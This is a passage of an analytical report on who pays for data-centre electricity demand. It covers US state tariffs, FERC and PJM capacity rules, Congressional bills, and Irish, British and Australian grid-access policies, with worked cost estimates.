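Georgia's commission left more to negotiation. A rule it adopted in January 2025 allows Georgia Power to demand longer contracts and minimum payments from new customers above 100 MW, and the commission reviews the contracts. Negotiating lets the utility match the terms to each project, but it also makes the result harder for outsiders to check, for the reasons Martin and Peskoe give in their review of special contracts.

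In 2025, Oregon's legislature required a separate customer class for large data centres, so that their costs are not included in the rates other businesses pay. It left the details to the state's utility commission.

Wilden (2026) reports in *Microsoft seeks Nevada tariff to shield ratepayers from data center costs* that Microsoft asked Nevada's commission for a "Ratepayer Protection Tariff" in May 2026. Large customers would pay for infrastructure built specifically for them, plus the usual charges for the rest of the grid. Microsoft's offer suggests that the industry now accepts direct charges for dedicated equipment. Costs are harder to assign for shared lines and power plants, where the usual charges can still spread part of a data centre's cost among other customers.

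### Promised savings and what became of them

Some utilities promise that large customers will lower household bills. CloudHQ cites a statement by PG&E, California's largest utility, that bills may fall by 1 to 2% for each gigawatt of new demand. The average-cost condition makes this more plausible for PG&E, whose rates are very high, than for a utility with lower rates that has to build new infrastructure.

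When regulators approved Georgia Power's 9,985 MW expansion in December 2025, the company agreed that revenue from large customers would put at least $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical household bill from 2029 to 2031. The commission's staff had warned during the case that the expansion could instead add $20 a month or more.

"Downward pressure" means that bills will be lower than they would otherwise have been. Georgia Power could therefore keep its promise while bills rise, if other costs grow faster than the saving. Nobody can check the promise before 2029, and doing so will require an estimate of what bills would have been without the saving. Demand has not collapsed so far. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026) puts the company's committed large load at more than 15 GW in April 2026, although this figure measures commitments rather than operating data centres.

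Ohio's tariff was meant to protect other customers from the costs of serving data centres, but it promised them no particular saving, and household bills there are still rising. In April 2026 the commission let AEP Ohio collect an extra $11 million a year for distribution, far less than the $97 million it requested, and added a minimum monthly charge for new data centres. The Consumers' Counsel said customers would pay higher rates, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). Shared equally among the company's roughly 1.5 million customers, the increase is about 60 cents a month each. This increase is little evidence for or against the tariff, because local wires wear out with or without data centres.

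Five data-centre companies have also provided $8.4 million for bill relief in AEP Ohio's territory. Shillcock (2026), in *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit*, calculates that this would reach about 21,000 people. Each would receive about $400 on average, which matters to a family behind on its bills. The total is tiny as compensation for a general rise in rates, because it amounts to less than $6 per customer.

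Arizona utility commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson said in an interview that regulators had promised for years that growth would pay for growth, and that customers now want proof (Howland, 2026, *Arizona's longest-tenured utility commissioner on large loads, affordability and Western markets*). A useful proof would compare what each large customer paid in a year with what the utility spent to serve it. Confidential contracts make that difficult for individual customers, but a commission could publish the totals for all large customers combined.

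### Why a good tariff can still leave households paying more

These tariffs reduce the financial loss when a project fails. In E3's model of a Virginia data centre that never opened, the new terms removed most of that loss.

These tariffs do little about the effect of a successful project on market prices. Severin Borenstein, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (Energy Institute Blog, 2026) that making a data centre cover its own wholesale costs does not change the balance of supply and demand.

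In the earlier example of a PJM auction with fixed supply, each additional 1,000 MW of demand raised total capacity costs by about $2.4 billion a year. The 300 MW customer would therefore raise them by about $700 million, while its minimum bill for wires is $30.6 million. When the auction price is at its cap, the extra demand adds to the shortage instead of the price.

AEP Ohio's customers can buy power from competing suppliers or from the utility's default service, which obtains it through auctions. If a large data centre suddenly returned to the default service when market prices were high, the cost of buying its power could fall on households. In August 2026 PUCO ordered data centres to give 180 days' notice before returning. AEP Ohio will then buy their power separately and charge them the entire cost, according to PUCO. The order does not prevent data centres from raising the market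 price of power.

A large customer can help ease a supply shortage by providing some capacity itself. In July 2025, Indiana Michigan Power asked the state's commission to approve a contract in which Google would transfer accredited capacity to the utility and take part in a custom programme to reduce its demand (Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission, 2026). Unlike a minimum bill, an arrangement like this addresses the shortage directly. It helps other customers most if the capacity is new, because buying existing capacity can leave less for everyone else.

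Even the cost of dedicated equipment is complicated. Borenstein notes that using up a line's spare capacity has a cost if demand is growing, even when nobody has to build anything that year. Under a tariff that charges only for new construction, the first data centre would get that spare capacity for free and the next customer would pay for a new line.

Brattle researchers recently estimated that a large new customer could cut other customers' rates by up to 6% or raise them by up to 9%, depending on the circumstances (summarised in Roberts, 2026, *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*). Roberts adds that regulators control most of the factors that determine the outcome. That seems right for a utility that owns its plants and sets one price for its own territory, but an Ohio commissioner has little control over a capacity price that depends on forecasts from Virginia.

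In a joint presentation, Berkeley Lab and Brattle Group list tariffs as one of three measures, along with easing system-wide limits on supply and delivery and reducing how much new capacity data centres require. If the other two fail, a tariff can still make a data centre pay its own share of the system's costs, but those costs will be higher for everyone.

Borenstein also questions whether regulators should try to undo the price effect. Nobody asks gas exporters to compensate Americans when exports raise the domestic price of gas, or owners of electric cars to compensate their neighbours for adding to electricity demand. He allows that the speed and size of data-centre growth may make this case different. To shield households from higher market prices, regulators would need to increase the supply of power or reduce how much data centres draw when it is scarce.

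## Rules on grid connection, new power plants and curtailment in the United States

State tariffs have little effect on regional market prices. In 2026, grid operators, federal regulators and Congress proposed wider rules for large loads, but few are in force yet.

### Who decides what

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over wholesale power sales and interstate transmission, and leaves retail sales and local distribution to the states.

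| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Retail rates and large-load tariffs | State commissions, for investor-owned utilities |
| Whether a company may build a power plant or line | Mostly the states |
| Rules of the regional energy and capacity markets | Grid operators, with FERC's approval |
| Charges for interstate transmission | FERC |
| Terms for connecting a large customer to transmission lines | Disputed |

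The last row is in dispute because data centres often connect directly to the transmission network, but they are retail customers, whose connections states have traditionally handled. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to standardise the procedures for connecting large loads. According to the law firm White & Case, his department argued that these connections are a critical part of open access to transmission, which FERC regulates.

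Jurisdiction over grid connections affects utility bills because whoever sets the terms of a connection can decide how long a project waits, what it pays for network upgrades and whether it must accept interruptions. A bill published by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee would settle the question of jurisdiction in FERC's favour and give it a year to write a final rule.

Most of Texas is an exception. Its grid has so few links to other states that FERC has little authority over it, so the Texas legislature and utility commission control the wholesale market and transmission as well as retail service.

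### FERC's orders of June 2026

On 18 June 2026 FERC issued orders to PJM and the five other grid operators it regulates. In the PJM case, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) found that the existing transmission rules appeared to be unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory. PJM and its transmission owners had 60 days to defend the rules or explain how they would change them. FERC listed four gaps:

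- procedures for requesting and studying transmission service for a large load, and operating rules once it is connected
- disclosure of what network upgrades cost, with a standard agreement for recovering the money
- transmission services for large loads that are willing and able to limit their use of the grid
- terms for power plants that serve a large load at the same site or close by

FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. It also gave PJM 30 days to report how it would find enough generation for such customers.

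These orders avoid much of the jurisdictional dispute because they concern the transmission service that a utility or power supplier obtains for a data centre. That service is closer to FERC's established authority than the data centre's own connection is. Sorg and Paullin reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026) that FERC did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted.

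The cost-recovery agreement is the part most likely to affect household bills. Suppose a data centre pays for $50 million of network upgrades under such an agreement. If the transmission owner also included the full $50 million in its rates, other customers would pay about $6 million a year, at the 12% annual charge used earlier, for equipment the data centre had already paid for. To prevent this double charge, FERC wants a mechanism that credits the data centre's payments against the owner's revenue requirement.

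Consumer advocates from five states objected that FERC had not addressed how to allocate the cost of network upgrades, as Howland reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026). Their complaint is reasonable, because an agreement can recover what a data centre owes only after someone has decided how much that is.

FERC can tailor the changes to each grid by using separate cases instead of a single national rule. The law firm Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) says this approach has worked in earlier disputes over transmission rates and limits the risk of litigation. Another law firm, White & Case, questions whether evidence gathered mainly for a national rule can support findings against individual grid operators, and warns that parties may struggle to take part in six cases at once.

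The grid operators filed their proposals with FERC on 16 November, about three months after the original deadline, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, which could avoid some unnecessary construction. If a 300 MW data centre and a 300 MW power plant apply separately for the same area, one study may find that lines are needed to bring power in, and the other that lines are needed to take it out. A joint study might find that neither set of lines is needed.

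FERC still has to rule on the proposals. It does not intend the changes to disrupt existing commercial arrangements, so much of the demand already under contract may stay on older terms, as in Ohio. In a statement quoted in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC will dictate the solution itself if a grid operator's proposal is inadequate.

### Making data centres bring their own capacity

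Better connection rules would do little to lower capacity prices. One remedy is to require each new data centre to add as much capacity as it uses.

In PJM's 2026/27 auction, each megawatt of peak demand required about 0.92 MW of accredited capacity. A 300 MW data centre would therefore have to provide about 275 MW. PJM credits a typical new gas plant with about 79% of its rated output, so the plant would need to be rated at roughly 350 MW. At the $2,000 to $2,500 per kW that utilities expect for 2030, it would cost about $700 million to $870 million.

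If a new power plant opens when the data centre does, supply and demand in the capacity market rise together and the auction price should hardly change. A contract with an existing nuclear plant would not offset the new demand, because it adds no capacity. Opening a new plant and a data centre together is also difficult, since a developer may build a data centre in two years but wait five for a large gas turbine.

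PJM's market monitor wants to move data centres from the main auction to a separate one open only to new power plants. The data centres would sign long-term contracts with the winning plants. Data centres without new supply would face curtailment, meaning orders to use less grid power, when the grid was short of power. The monitor also opposes letting utilities build plants for data centres and recover the cost through regulated rates, because other customers would bear the risk, Utility Dive reports.

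PJM instead chose a one-time purchase of new capacity, which it calls the reliability backstop. The table compares the two approaches, using the revised plan that PJM (2026) filed on 29 October.

| | Market monitor's plan | PJM's backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs up for the new supply | Data centres | PJM buys, and electricity suppliers pay |
| How much | Enough for all the data centres in the separate auction | Enough to fill the shortfall from the July 2026 auction, recalculated in 2027 |
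| Contract | Long-term | Up to 15 years |
| Price limit | Set by competition among new plants | An average of $555 per MW-day |
| Status | PJM has not adopted it | FERC accepted part of it in September 2026, and PJM has since revised it |

### What the backstop would cost, and who would pay

A price of $555 per MW-day is about $203,000 per megawatt a year. Buying the full 6,831 MW missing from the July auction at that price would cost PJM about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years, before any offsetting income.

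The limit is almost the same as PJM's estimate of the July auction price without a cap. That price would have cost customers an extra $13.3 billion for one year. The backstop would pay that price only for new supply, not for every existing plant. This makes it a much cheaper way to attract new plants, provided they would not have been built anyway.

PJM may also buy much less than it first planned. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts of large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM might need as little as 630 MW, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). At the maximum price, 630 MW would cost about $128 million a year. The gap between 630 and 6,831 MW supports critics' claim that PJM's forecasts were inflated, though the July auction price is already final.

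FERC's main concern was who would pay. In late September it approved only part of the plan, and its chairman, Laura Swett, criticised what she called a "mess", as Howland reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026). PJM says FERC "largely accepted" the proposal and suspended it for five months to settle certain topics. Both descriptions fit, because the plan's purchasing rules survived but its cost allocation had to change.

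Under the revised plan, PJM would compare the actual summer peak of 2026 with the forecast for 2028/29 and divide the cost among its zones according to the growth in firm large loads. It would then charge the electricity suppliers in each zone. PJM wants to open bidding on 1 March 2027 and publish the results on 10 May.

Those charges could still reach households. Suppose suppliers in one zone sell 40 TWh a year and the zone accounts for a fifth of the growth. If PJM bought the full 6,831 MW at the maximum price, those suppliers would owe about $277 million a year. If they spread that cost evenly over every kWh sold, a household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $7 more each month. If PJM bought 630 MW instead, the increase would be about 64 cents. If suppliers passed the cost only to large loads, households would pay none of it.

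States have more say over that last step than PJM does. When PJM first filed the plan, it said the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026).

Owners of existing plants earn more when capacity is scarce, so a purchase limited to new supply threatens their income. They can also argue that investors will stop building unsubsidised plants if they expect PJM to keep adding contracted ones to the market. This objection is serious for repeated purchases but weaker for a single purchase of 630 MW.

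A technology company that has already paid for a new plant could object to paying again through the backstop. PJM's plan partly addresses this by subtracting from the total any qualifying capacity that large loads buy privately. But this lowers the total for everyone, and a company's own share would depend on how its supplier passed on the charge.

States want the supply but don't want their residents to pay for data centres in other states. Dividing the cost by zone helps New Jersey if most of the growth is in Virginia and Ohio. It also gives each utility a reason to report less growth than it expects, whereas previously it had more reason to overstate growth.

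### Interruptible service

If PJM could rely on the 300 MW data centre to disconnect during shortages, it could buy about 275 MW less capacity, and the site might connect years earlier.

PJM tried to combine this idea with the requirement to bring new supply. Its plan included an interim service under which PJM could curtail large loads that had no matching new generation. On 9 October FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

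A rule about which retail customers lose power first raises a jurisdictional problem because it comes close to setting the terms of retail service. Two identical data centres, one connected in 2024 and the other in 2028, illustrate the discrimination problem. Both add to a shortage, but only the newer one would have to provide a power plant or accept interruptions. Supporters can reply that the older site connected when the grid had spare capacity. The market monitor's plan relies on similar distinctions, so the ruling probably makes that plan harder to adopt too.

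FERC has approved an interruptible, or non-firm, transmission service for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in parts of the central United States. It also accepted that operator's optional process for connecting power plants needed to serve large loads, POWER Magazine reports. In its June orders, FERC asked for services for customers who are willing to limit their use. Grid operators therefore seem to have more freedom to offer customers a benefit for accepting interruptions, such as a faster connection, than to impose interruptions on them.

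In December 2025, FERC had already set some rules for data centres beside power plants. It told PJM to create new transmission services for sites that limit how much power they take from the grid. The order also bars an existing plant from withdrawing capacity from the grid to serve a data centre until the upgrades needed for reliability are in service, and it requires the plant's owner to pay for them, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. This protects other customers from the cost of the upgrades, but it doesn't replace the plant's output in the market, so energy and capacity prices could still rise.

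### Texas and Pennsylvania

Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, covers new customers of 75 MW or more. Developers must disclose whether they have made similar connection requests elsewhere in the state. During an emergency, the grid operator can make newly connected sites reduce demand or switch to backup generators, a requirement FERC would not let PJM impose.

On 18 September 2026 the Texas utility commission adopted connection standards for large loads under the law. They are weaker than those it proposed in March. The commission dropped a non-refundable connection fee and extended developers' deadlines for starting to take power, as DiGangi reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026).

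Dropping the fee may prove a mistake. The Texas grid operator had requests for 474 GW, several times the highest demand its grid has served, and in Ohio most of the doubtful projects dropped out when developers had to pay for a study. Longer deadlines are easier to defend, because a serious developer can miss a deadline while waiting for a transformer. The standards alone will not let new projects connect, because Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause in August.

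The Texas measures mainly reduce the risk of building lines for projects that are never built and of cutting off homes to keep data centres running. They do less to limit wholesale prices, because power can be very expensive for many hours before the grid operator declares an emergency, and a data centre may keep running throughout that time.

Pennsylvania's utility commission decided in September to consider changes to ratemaking, utilities' return on equity and curtailment as data-centre demand grows, according to DiGangi's *Pennsylvania PUC to consider ratemaking, ROE and curtailment* (2026). The inquiry does not yet bind utilities or data centres.

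Return on equity is the part of the allowed return that goes to shareholders. If a utility has a rate base of $10 billion, half of it financed by shareholders, cutting this return by one percentage point lowers its revenue requirement by $50 million a year before taxes. If the utility sells 20 TWh a year, a household using 1,000 kWh a month would save about $2.50 a month. A lower return would also weaken the utility's incentive to build more than it needs, but if the return were too low, investors might not finance necessary lines.

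Pennsylvania cannot use this method to reduce capacity prices. Its utilities mostly deliver power and do not own plants, and FERC sets their return on transmission. Curtailment could have more effect, particularly since FERC's October ruling left authority over it largely with the states. But if Pennsylvania alone made its data centres interruptible, customers across PJM would benefit from the lower capacity price while Pennsylvania's sites bore the inconvenience. Developers might then prefer Ohio. Unlike Texas, Pennsylvania therefore has a reason to wait for its neighbours to act.

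### The principles, the pledge and the House bill

In January 2026 the governors of all 13 PJM states and the White House's National Energy Dominance Council issued a joint statement of principles. Besides the extended price limits, they called for an emergency purchase of power supply and faster construction of reliable plants. The statement was not binding, but PJM's backstop follows it closely.

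In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) backed FERC's request for a different cost allocation. The department said large loads should be able to "build, bring, or buy" the capacity they need. This is the department's position, but FERC makes the decision on the revised backstop.

Seven companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They promised to cover the energy costs of their own data centres, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie, Chairman Latta, and Rep. Evans on the Introduction*. The pledge is voluntary, and people could still disagree about which costs are a company's own and whether they include its effect on market prices.

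The House tried to turn the pledge into law. On 16 September it passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3, ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026) reports. The committee version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), set out a federal standard with two main parts:

1. A data centre with a peak of 100 MW or more must pay the full incremental cost of the generation, transmission and distribution upgrades needed to serve it, even if it ends its contract early.
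2. Before building those upgrades, the utility must obtain a financial guarantee or a contribution that covers their cost.

State commissions would have had a year to begin considering the standard and two years to decide on it, and they could have rejected it. Gold explained in *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs* (2026) that under current law, Congress cannot force state regulators to follow federal standards when they set electricity rates.

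A state would not have had to consider the standard if it had already adopted a comparable one, held a proceeding on one or put one to a vote in its legislature, even if the legislature had rejected it. The standard would have covered only contracts that data centres requested or signed after the law took effect, and its 100 MW threshold was four times Ohio's.

The research firm ClearView Energy Partners concluded that the bill would "largely reinforce" the spread of large-load tariffs, according to Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026). That seems right for states where utilities own their power plants. Where customers buy through a market, the bill would not have changed the effect on prices, because utilities there build no plants and so have no generation upgrades to charge for.

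The Senate blocked the bill twice. Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) reports that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio failed to win quick passage on 17 September. On 30 September a vote to advance the bill failed 57 to 43, short of the 60 votes needed. Only four Democrats supported it, according to Boudreaux's *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans* (2026). National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026) reports that Democrats called the bill little more than political messaging before the midterm elections. That criticism was fair as far as the bill's legal force was concerned, but nearly every House Democrat who voted had supported the bill two weeks earlier.

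## How other countries ration and price grid access for data centres

In October 2026 FERC stopped PJM from imposing curtailment on data centres that connected without bringing new power plants. Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) had adopted a stricter rule ten months earlier. The CRU sets both connection policy and network charges for the whole country, so it does not face the split between federal and state authority that blocked PJM.

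### Ireland's halt on new connections

Data centres used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, about five times their share in the United States. Homes used 28%. According to the Central Statistics Office, data-centre use rose from 1,240 GWh in 2015 to 7,663 GWh in 2025, an average draw of about 875 MW. All other use rose by only 8% over the same period. The CRU's *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025) attributes 85% of the growth in demand between 2015 and 2023 to data centres.

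By 2021 Ireland was at risk of running short of power plants. The energy regulator, the CRU, ordered emergency generation, and that November it told the network companies to offer a data centre a connection only if the connection was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU said a moratorium would not be appropriate, but the law firm William Fry describes the effect as a "de facto" moratorium. It mainly affected Dublin, which has 97% of Ireland's data centres and a congested grid.

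Data centres still used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021, presumably because sites with older contracts were filling up with servers. Annual growth in their electricity use slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2025. A parliamentary committee heard in September 2026 that data centres could account for about 35% of demand by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI ‘require power in excess of that* (2026).

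### The 2025 connection policy

The CRU replaced the 2021 restrictions on 12 December 2025. *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), a summary by the law firm Matheson, sets out three size bands based on the maximum power a site may draw, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a data centre, one MVA is roughly one megawatt.

| Maximum draw | What the data centre must provide |
|---|---|
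| Below 1 MVA | Nothing extra |
| 1 to 10 MVA | Generation on site that can cover its full draw |
| 10 MVA or more | Generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can cover its full draw and sells into the wholesale market |

A site in the top band cannot start taking power, or increase to its full draw, until the matching plant or storage is ready. "Nearby" has no fixed distance, but the plant must at least be electrically close, for example at the same node. Within six years of connecting, all sites of 1 MVA or more must also match 80% of their annual use with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland.

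Suppose a developer wants 100 MW for a data centre. The CRU, like PJM, counts only part of a plant's rated capacity. If it counted 79% for a gas plant, as PJM does, the developer would need a plant of about 127 MW, which would cost roughly $250 million to $320 million at the American prices given earlier. At a load factor of 80%, the data centre would also need about 560 GWh of renewable electricity a year, the output of some 210 MW of wind turbines averaging 30% of capacity.

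The matching plant should largely offset the data centre's effect on the supply of capacity, but it offers less protection against high energy prices. The renewable requirement applies over a year, so the data centre may still depend on gas on a windless evening. If gas was already setting the price, a new gas plant does little to lower it.

In Ireland's capacity auctions, power plants built for data centres may bid only for one-year contracts, while other new plants normally get ten years. Respondents to the CRU's consultation had worried that demand from new data centres, and the plants built for them, would distort the auctions. The limit leaves more of the investment risk with the developer but probably makes the plants more expensive to finance.

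If a data centre breaks the rules, the network companies can reduce the power it may draw or make its supply interruptible. These penalties are a stronger threat than a fine, but they don't recover the cost of an unused substation. Matheson's summary doesn't mention a minimum bill or exit fee.

In its proposed decision, the CRU said it aimed to give data centres a route to connection while protecting security of supply and limiting the effect on renewable targets and emissions. It did not mention household bills among these aims. The policy excludes existing sites and applications made before 12 December 2025, so it will take years to affect most data-centre demand. In January 2026 the Irish government announced a plan to attract more data centres, preferably near renewable power.

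### Who pays for the Irish network

In 2009, Ireland's energy regulator deliberately moved network costs from large electricity users to households. The government was worried about employers that used a lot of electricity during the recession, and the regulator gave them a rebate of 1.5003 cents per kWh plus €8.63 per kVA for the year from October, according to a record of the Oireachtas (2023), Ireland's parliament. A factory using 50 GWh through a 10 MVA connection would have received about €836,000.

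The policy shifted about €50 million a year in network costs from large users to other customers. It was meant to protect industrial jobs, but data centres had grown to 18% of demand by 2022 and presumably received much of the benefit. In April 2022 the CRU told the network companies that it would end the policy from October, as a minister later explained to the Oireachtas (2023).

Energy Ireland's *CRU aims to incentivise demand reduction in challenging times* (2023) says the change cut household bills by an average of €40 a year, or 12%. The 12% must refer to network charges, since €40 is 12% of about €333 and a whole bill was far more than that. Across about 2 million households, €40 each comes to €80 million, more than the €50 million the policy was supposed to move. A billing error may explain some of the difference. In its *Opening Statement for Joint Oireachtas Committee on Climate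 Action* (2023), the CRU said that ESB Networks, which runs the local grid, had applied the policy wrongly the whole time it was in force, and that households would get the money back through lower charges in 2023/24.

Another part of the same decision was less favourable to households. The CRU had proposed to collect €100 million through new charges on large users, including one that would apply when renewables supplied less than a quarter of the country's power. *Large users will pay 10% more for peak-time electricity use* (The Irish Times, 2022) reports that it dropped the plan and recovered the money from all customer groups. European proposals at the time favoured paying customers to cut demand over penalising those who could not. The CRU kept prices 10% higher between 5 and 7 p.m. than during the rest of the day, but lowered the off-peak rate so that customers with steady demand would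 pay no more overall. This gave a typical data centre, which has steady demand, little reason to change its electricity use.

The current dispute is about charges up to 2030. The CRU's *Price Review Six Impact Analysis Note* (2025) gives draft estimates of these charges for typical customers. *Households forced to pay more to subsidise energy bills for big companies*, by the Sinn Féin politician Lynn Boylan, quotes the final percentages.

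| Customer | Network charges in 2024/25 | Draft estimate for 2029/30 | Change in draft | Change in final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | €374 | €404 to €454 | +8 to +21% | +15 to +28% |
| Extra-large user | €6.48 million | €5.29 to €6.26 million | −18 to −3% | −20 to −6% |

Boylan calls this a system "rigged against ordinary people". The CRU says most of the new investment is in local distribution networks, which the largest users hardly use, while transmission charges are due to fall. For the local networks at least, this follows the principle that users should pay the costs they cause. The comparison also depends on the starting year, because extra-large users' network charges had risen by 167% over the previous four years, compared with 35% for households. If the final percentages use the same starting year, extra-large users will be paying about 115 to 150% more in 2029/30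 than in 2020/21, and households about 55 to 75% more.

Part of the earlier increase probably came from emergency generation and the end of the 2009 arrangement, so neither period reliably shows who is subsidising whom. Nor does a comparison put to the CRU in September 2026, that households pay twice as much per unit as data centres. *Reduced gas prices for data centres ruled out by energy regulator* (Ní Aodha, 2026) reports that Jim Gannon, a CRU commissioner, responded by encouraging customers to switch supplier where they could. He would have given a better answer by showing how much of the gap comes from the cost of local wires.

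The complaint is stronger for shared transmission equipment. Eve Ryan, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, argues in a report that data centres' connection fees do not cover all the grid reinforcement they require, and that everyone pays the rest through network charges. *Households footing bill for data centres, new report finds* (Finnerty, 2026) describes the main example, a €100 million substation at Castlebaggot in west Dublin whose capacity all went to data centres.

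At the 3.85% return in the CRU's draft, and with a 40-year life, that substation would cost about €6.4 million in its first year before upkeep. Each household would owe about €3 if households paid all of it, but data centres pay transmission charges too. Higher network charges added €41.25 to a typical household's annual bill from October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Household electricity bills to rise from October following increased network charges* (2026), so one substation accounts for very little of the increase.

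Ryan's warning that costs could be stranded if AI companies cut back is harder to dismiss. She recommends binding commitments and take-or-pay terms, which many American utilities already use.

### The Irish estimate of what households have paid

The main Irish estimate concerns wholesale prices and comes from campaigners' research, not the CRU. *The Cost of Data Centres* (Fearon, 2026) estimated that data centres cost the average household €360 between 2015 and 2023, or €40 a year, and all households a total of €715 million. Friends of the Earth Ireland and Beyond Fossil Fuels commissioned the work, and Friends of the Earth is petitioning for a moratorium.

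Fearon used hourly data on prices and residual demand, which is the demand left for gas and other conventional plants after wind and solar. For example, if demand is 4,500 MW and wind supplies 1,500 MW, residual demand is 3,000 MW. If data centres use 700 MW, residual demand without them would be 2,300 MW. Fearon estimated the price at both levels from how prices usually move with residual demand, and attributed the difference to data centres. According to CUSP's *The Cost of Data Centres* (2026), the effect arises because gas sets the price in more hours.

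Like the PJM market monitor's reruns, this estimate holds the supply of power plants fixed, which is a stronger assumption over nine years than for a single auction. Without data centres, investors might have built fewer wind farms, for example, which would have made the saving smaller. The estimate also counts only the wholesale effect and does not offset it with what data centres pay towards the network.

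The timing of the cost on bills is also uncertain. Wholesale gas prices peaked in 2022 at ten times their historic norm, but the CRU told parliament that suppliers had bought much of their power in advance. This protected most customers from the worst prices, the CRU said, but delayed the benefit when prices fell. According to RTÉ, the national broadcaster, the report says that its findings rest on assumptions but that the overall trend is clear.

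Friends of the Earth's *The cost of data centre growth in Ireland* (2026) projects another €1.43 billion in costs to households between 2025 and 2034. This projection needs more caution than the report's estimate of past costs. Friends of the Earth elsewhere gives a range of €295 to €644 per household. Dividing €1.43 billion by €644 gives about 2.2 million households, a plausible number for the period, so the €1.43 billion appears to be the top of the range. The bottom would be about €650 million. In its headline, The Journal's *Ireland's data centre energy drain* reports that Big Tech "added" €1.4 billion to bills, as if households had already paid it.

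### Britain and Australia

Britain mostly rations connections through a queue. To make developers show that they are serious, its regulator, Ofgem, has proposed a commitment fee of 2.5 to 7.5% of the average cost of a data-centre project, according to the LSE. At the $30 billion per gigawatt used earlier for American sites, a 100 MW project would owe $75 million to $225 million. Like Ohio's study fee, this should remove doubtful requests, but it could also deter smaller developers with sound projects.

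Britain has moved in the other direction on network costs. Ofgem (2022) reduced what new customers pay to connect to local distribution networks, so general charges cover more of the cost, though it kept some protections for bill payers. It also required an interruptible option for larger users, with limits on how much the network may curtail them and an end date for the arrangement. American grid operators are only now designing similar services. Transmission charges depend on a customer's capacity, consumption and location (TEC, *Electricity Non-Commodity Charges Update*, 2025), so a data centre can pay more where it adds more to costs.

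The available British estimate shows a saving for existing customers, rather than the added cost in the Irish one. Boswall, in *Data Centres' Dilution Dividend*, calculates that new data centres would save existing customers £1.8 billion to £2.2 billion a year by sharing the network's fixed costs. The average household would save £16 to £20 a year. Across about 28 million households, that is around a quarter of the total, so businesses would get most of the benefit.

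This applies the average-cost argument to the electricity network. The argument holds while Ofgem's five-year spending limits remain in place and the new sites need no reinforcement beyond what those limits already allow. Boswall also assumes that data centres pay full charges, without the relief that some manufacturers get, so any discount for AI sites would shrink the saving. The estimate is one writer's projection, which is much weaker evidence than a study of bills.

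Australia's proposed approach is closer to Ireland's. Energy ministers have agreed that data centres should offset their demand with renewable generation, and the Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the market's rules, has recommended how. Large sites would have to support new renewable plants and contract for enough batteries, stored hydro or similar capacity to cover their demand when those plants are not producing, according to SolarQuotes' *Data Centres Told BYO Power And Don’t Send Households The Bill*. They would also register as market participants so that the grid operator could see how much power they expected to use. Australia's measures are still recommendations, whereas Ireland's rules already apply to new applications.

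### Comparing the estimates with American ones

Household electricity use differs widely between countries, so the table converts each estimate to an amount per kWh. The Irish figure assumes about 4,600 kWh a year per household.

| Estimate | What it counts | Effect per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2015–2023 (Fearon) | Wholesale prices | About +0.9 euro cents |
| Britain, future (Boswall) | Fixed network costs | −0.5 to −0.6 pence |
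| United States, late 2025 (Kay and colleagues) | Wholesale energy | +0.05 to +0.2 US cents |
| PJM, 2026 (market monitor) | Capacity | About +1 US cent |
| Texas, 2030 (Zhou and colleagues) | Wholesale energy and new transmission | +1.6 US cents |

Fearon's study and the one by Kay and colleagues are the most comparable, because both model existing wholesale markets without data centres. Data centres averaged about 11% of Irish demand over the period Fearon studied, while their share of American demand was less than half that. After adjusting for this difference, the Irish effect is still roughly two to seven times as large as the American one.

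Gas probably explains much of the gap. The CRU cites European regulators' finding that high gas prices hit Ireland especially hard because it depends heavily on gas and has relatively few connections to other grids. Most American regions had much cheaper gas in those years and could use coal plants or imports. An Irish result from 2022 is therefore a poor guide to Ohio, but a useful warning about what a gas shortage could do in an isolated market such as Texas.

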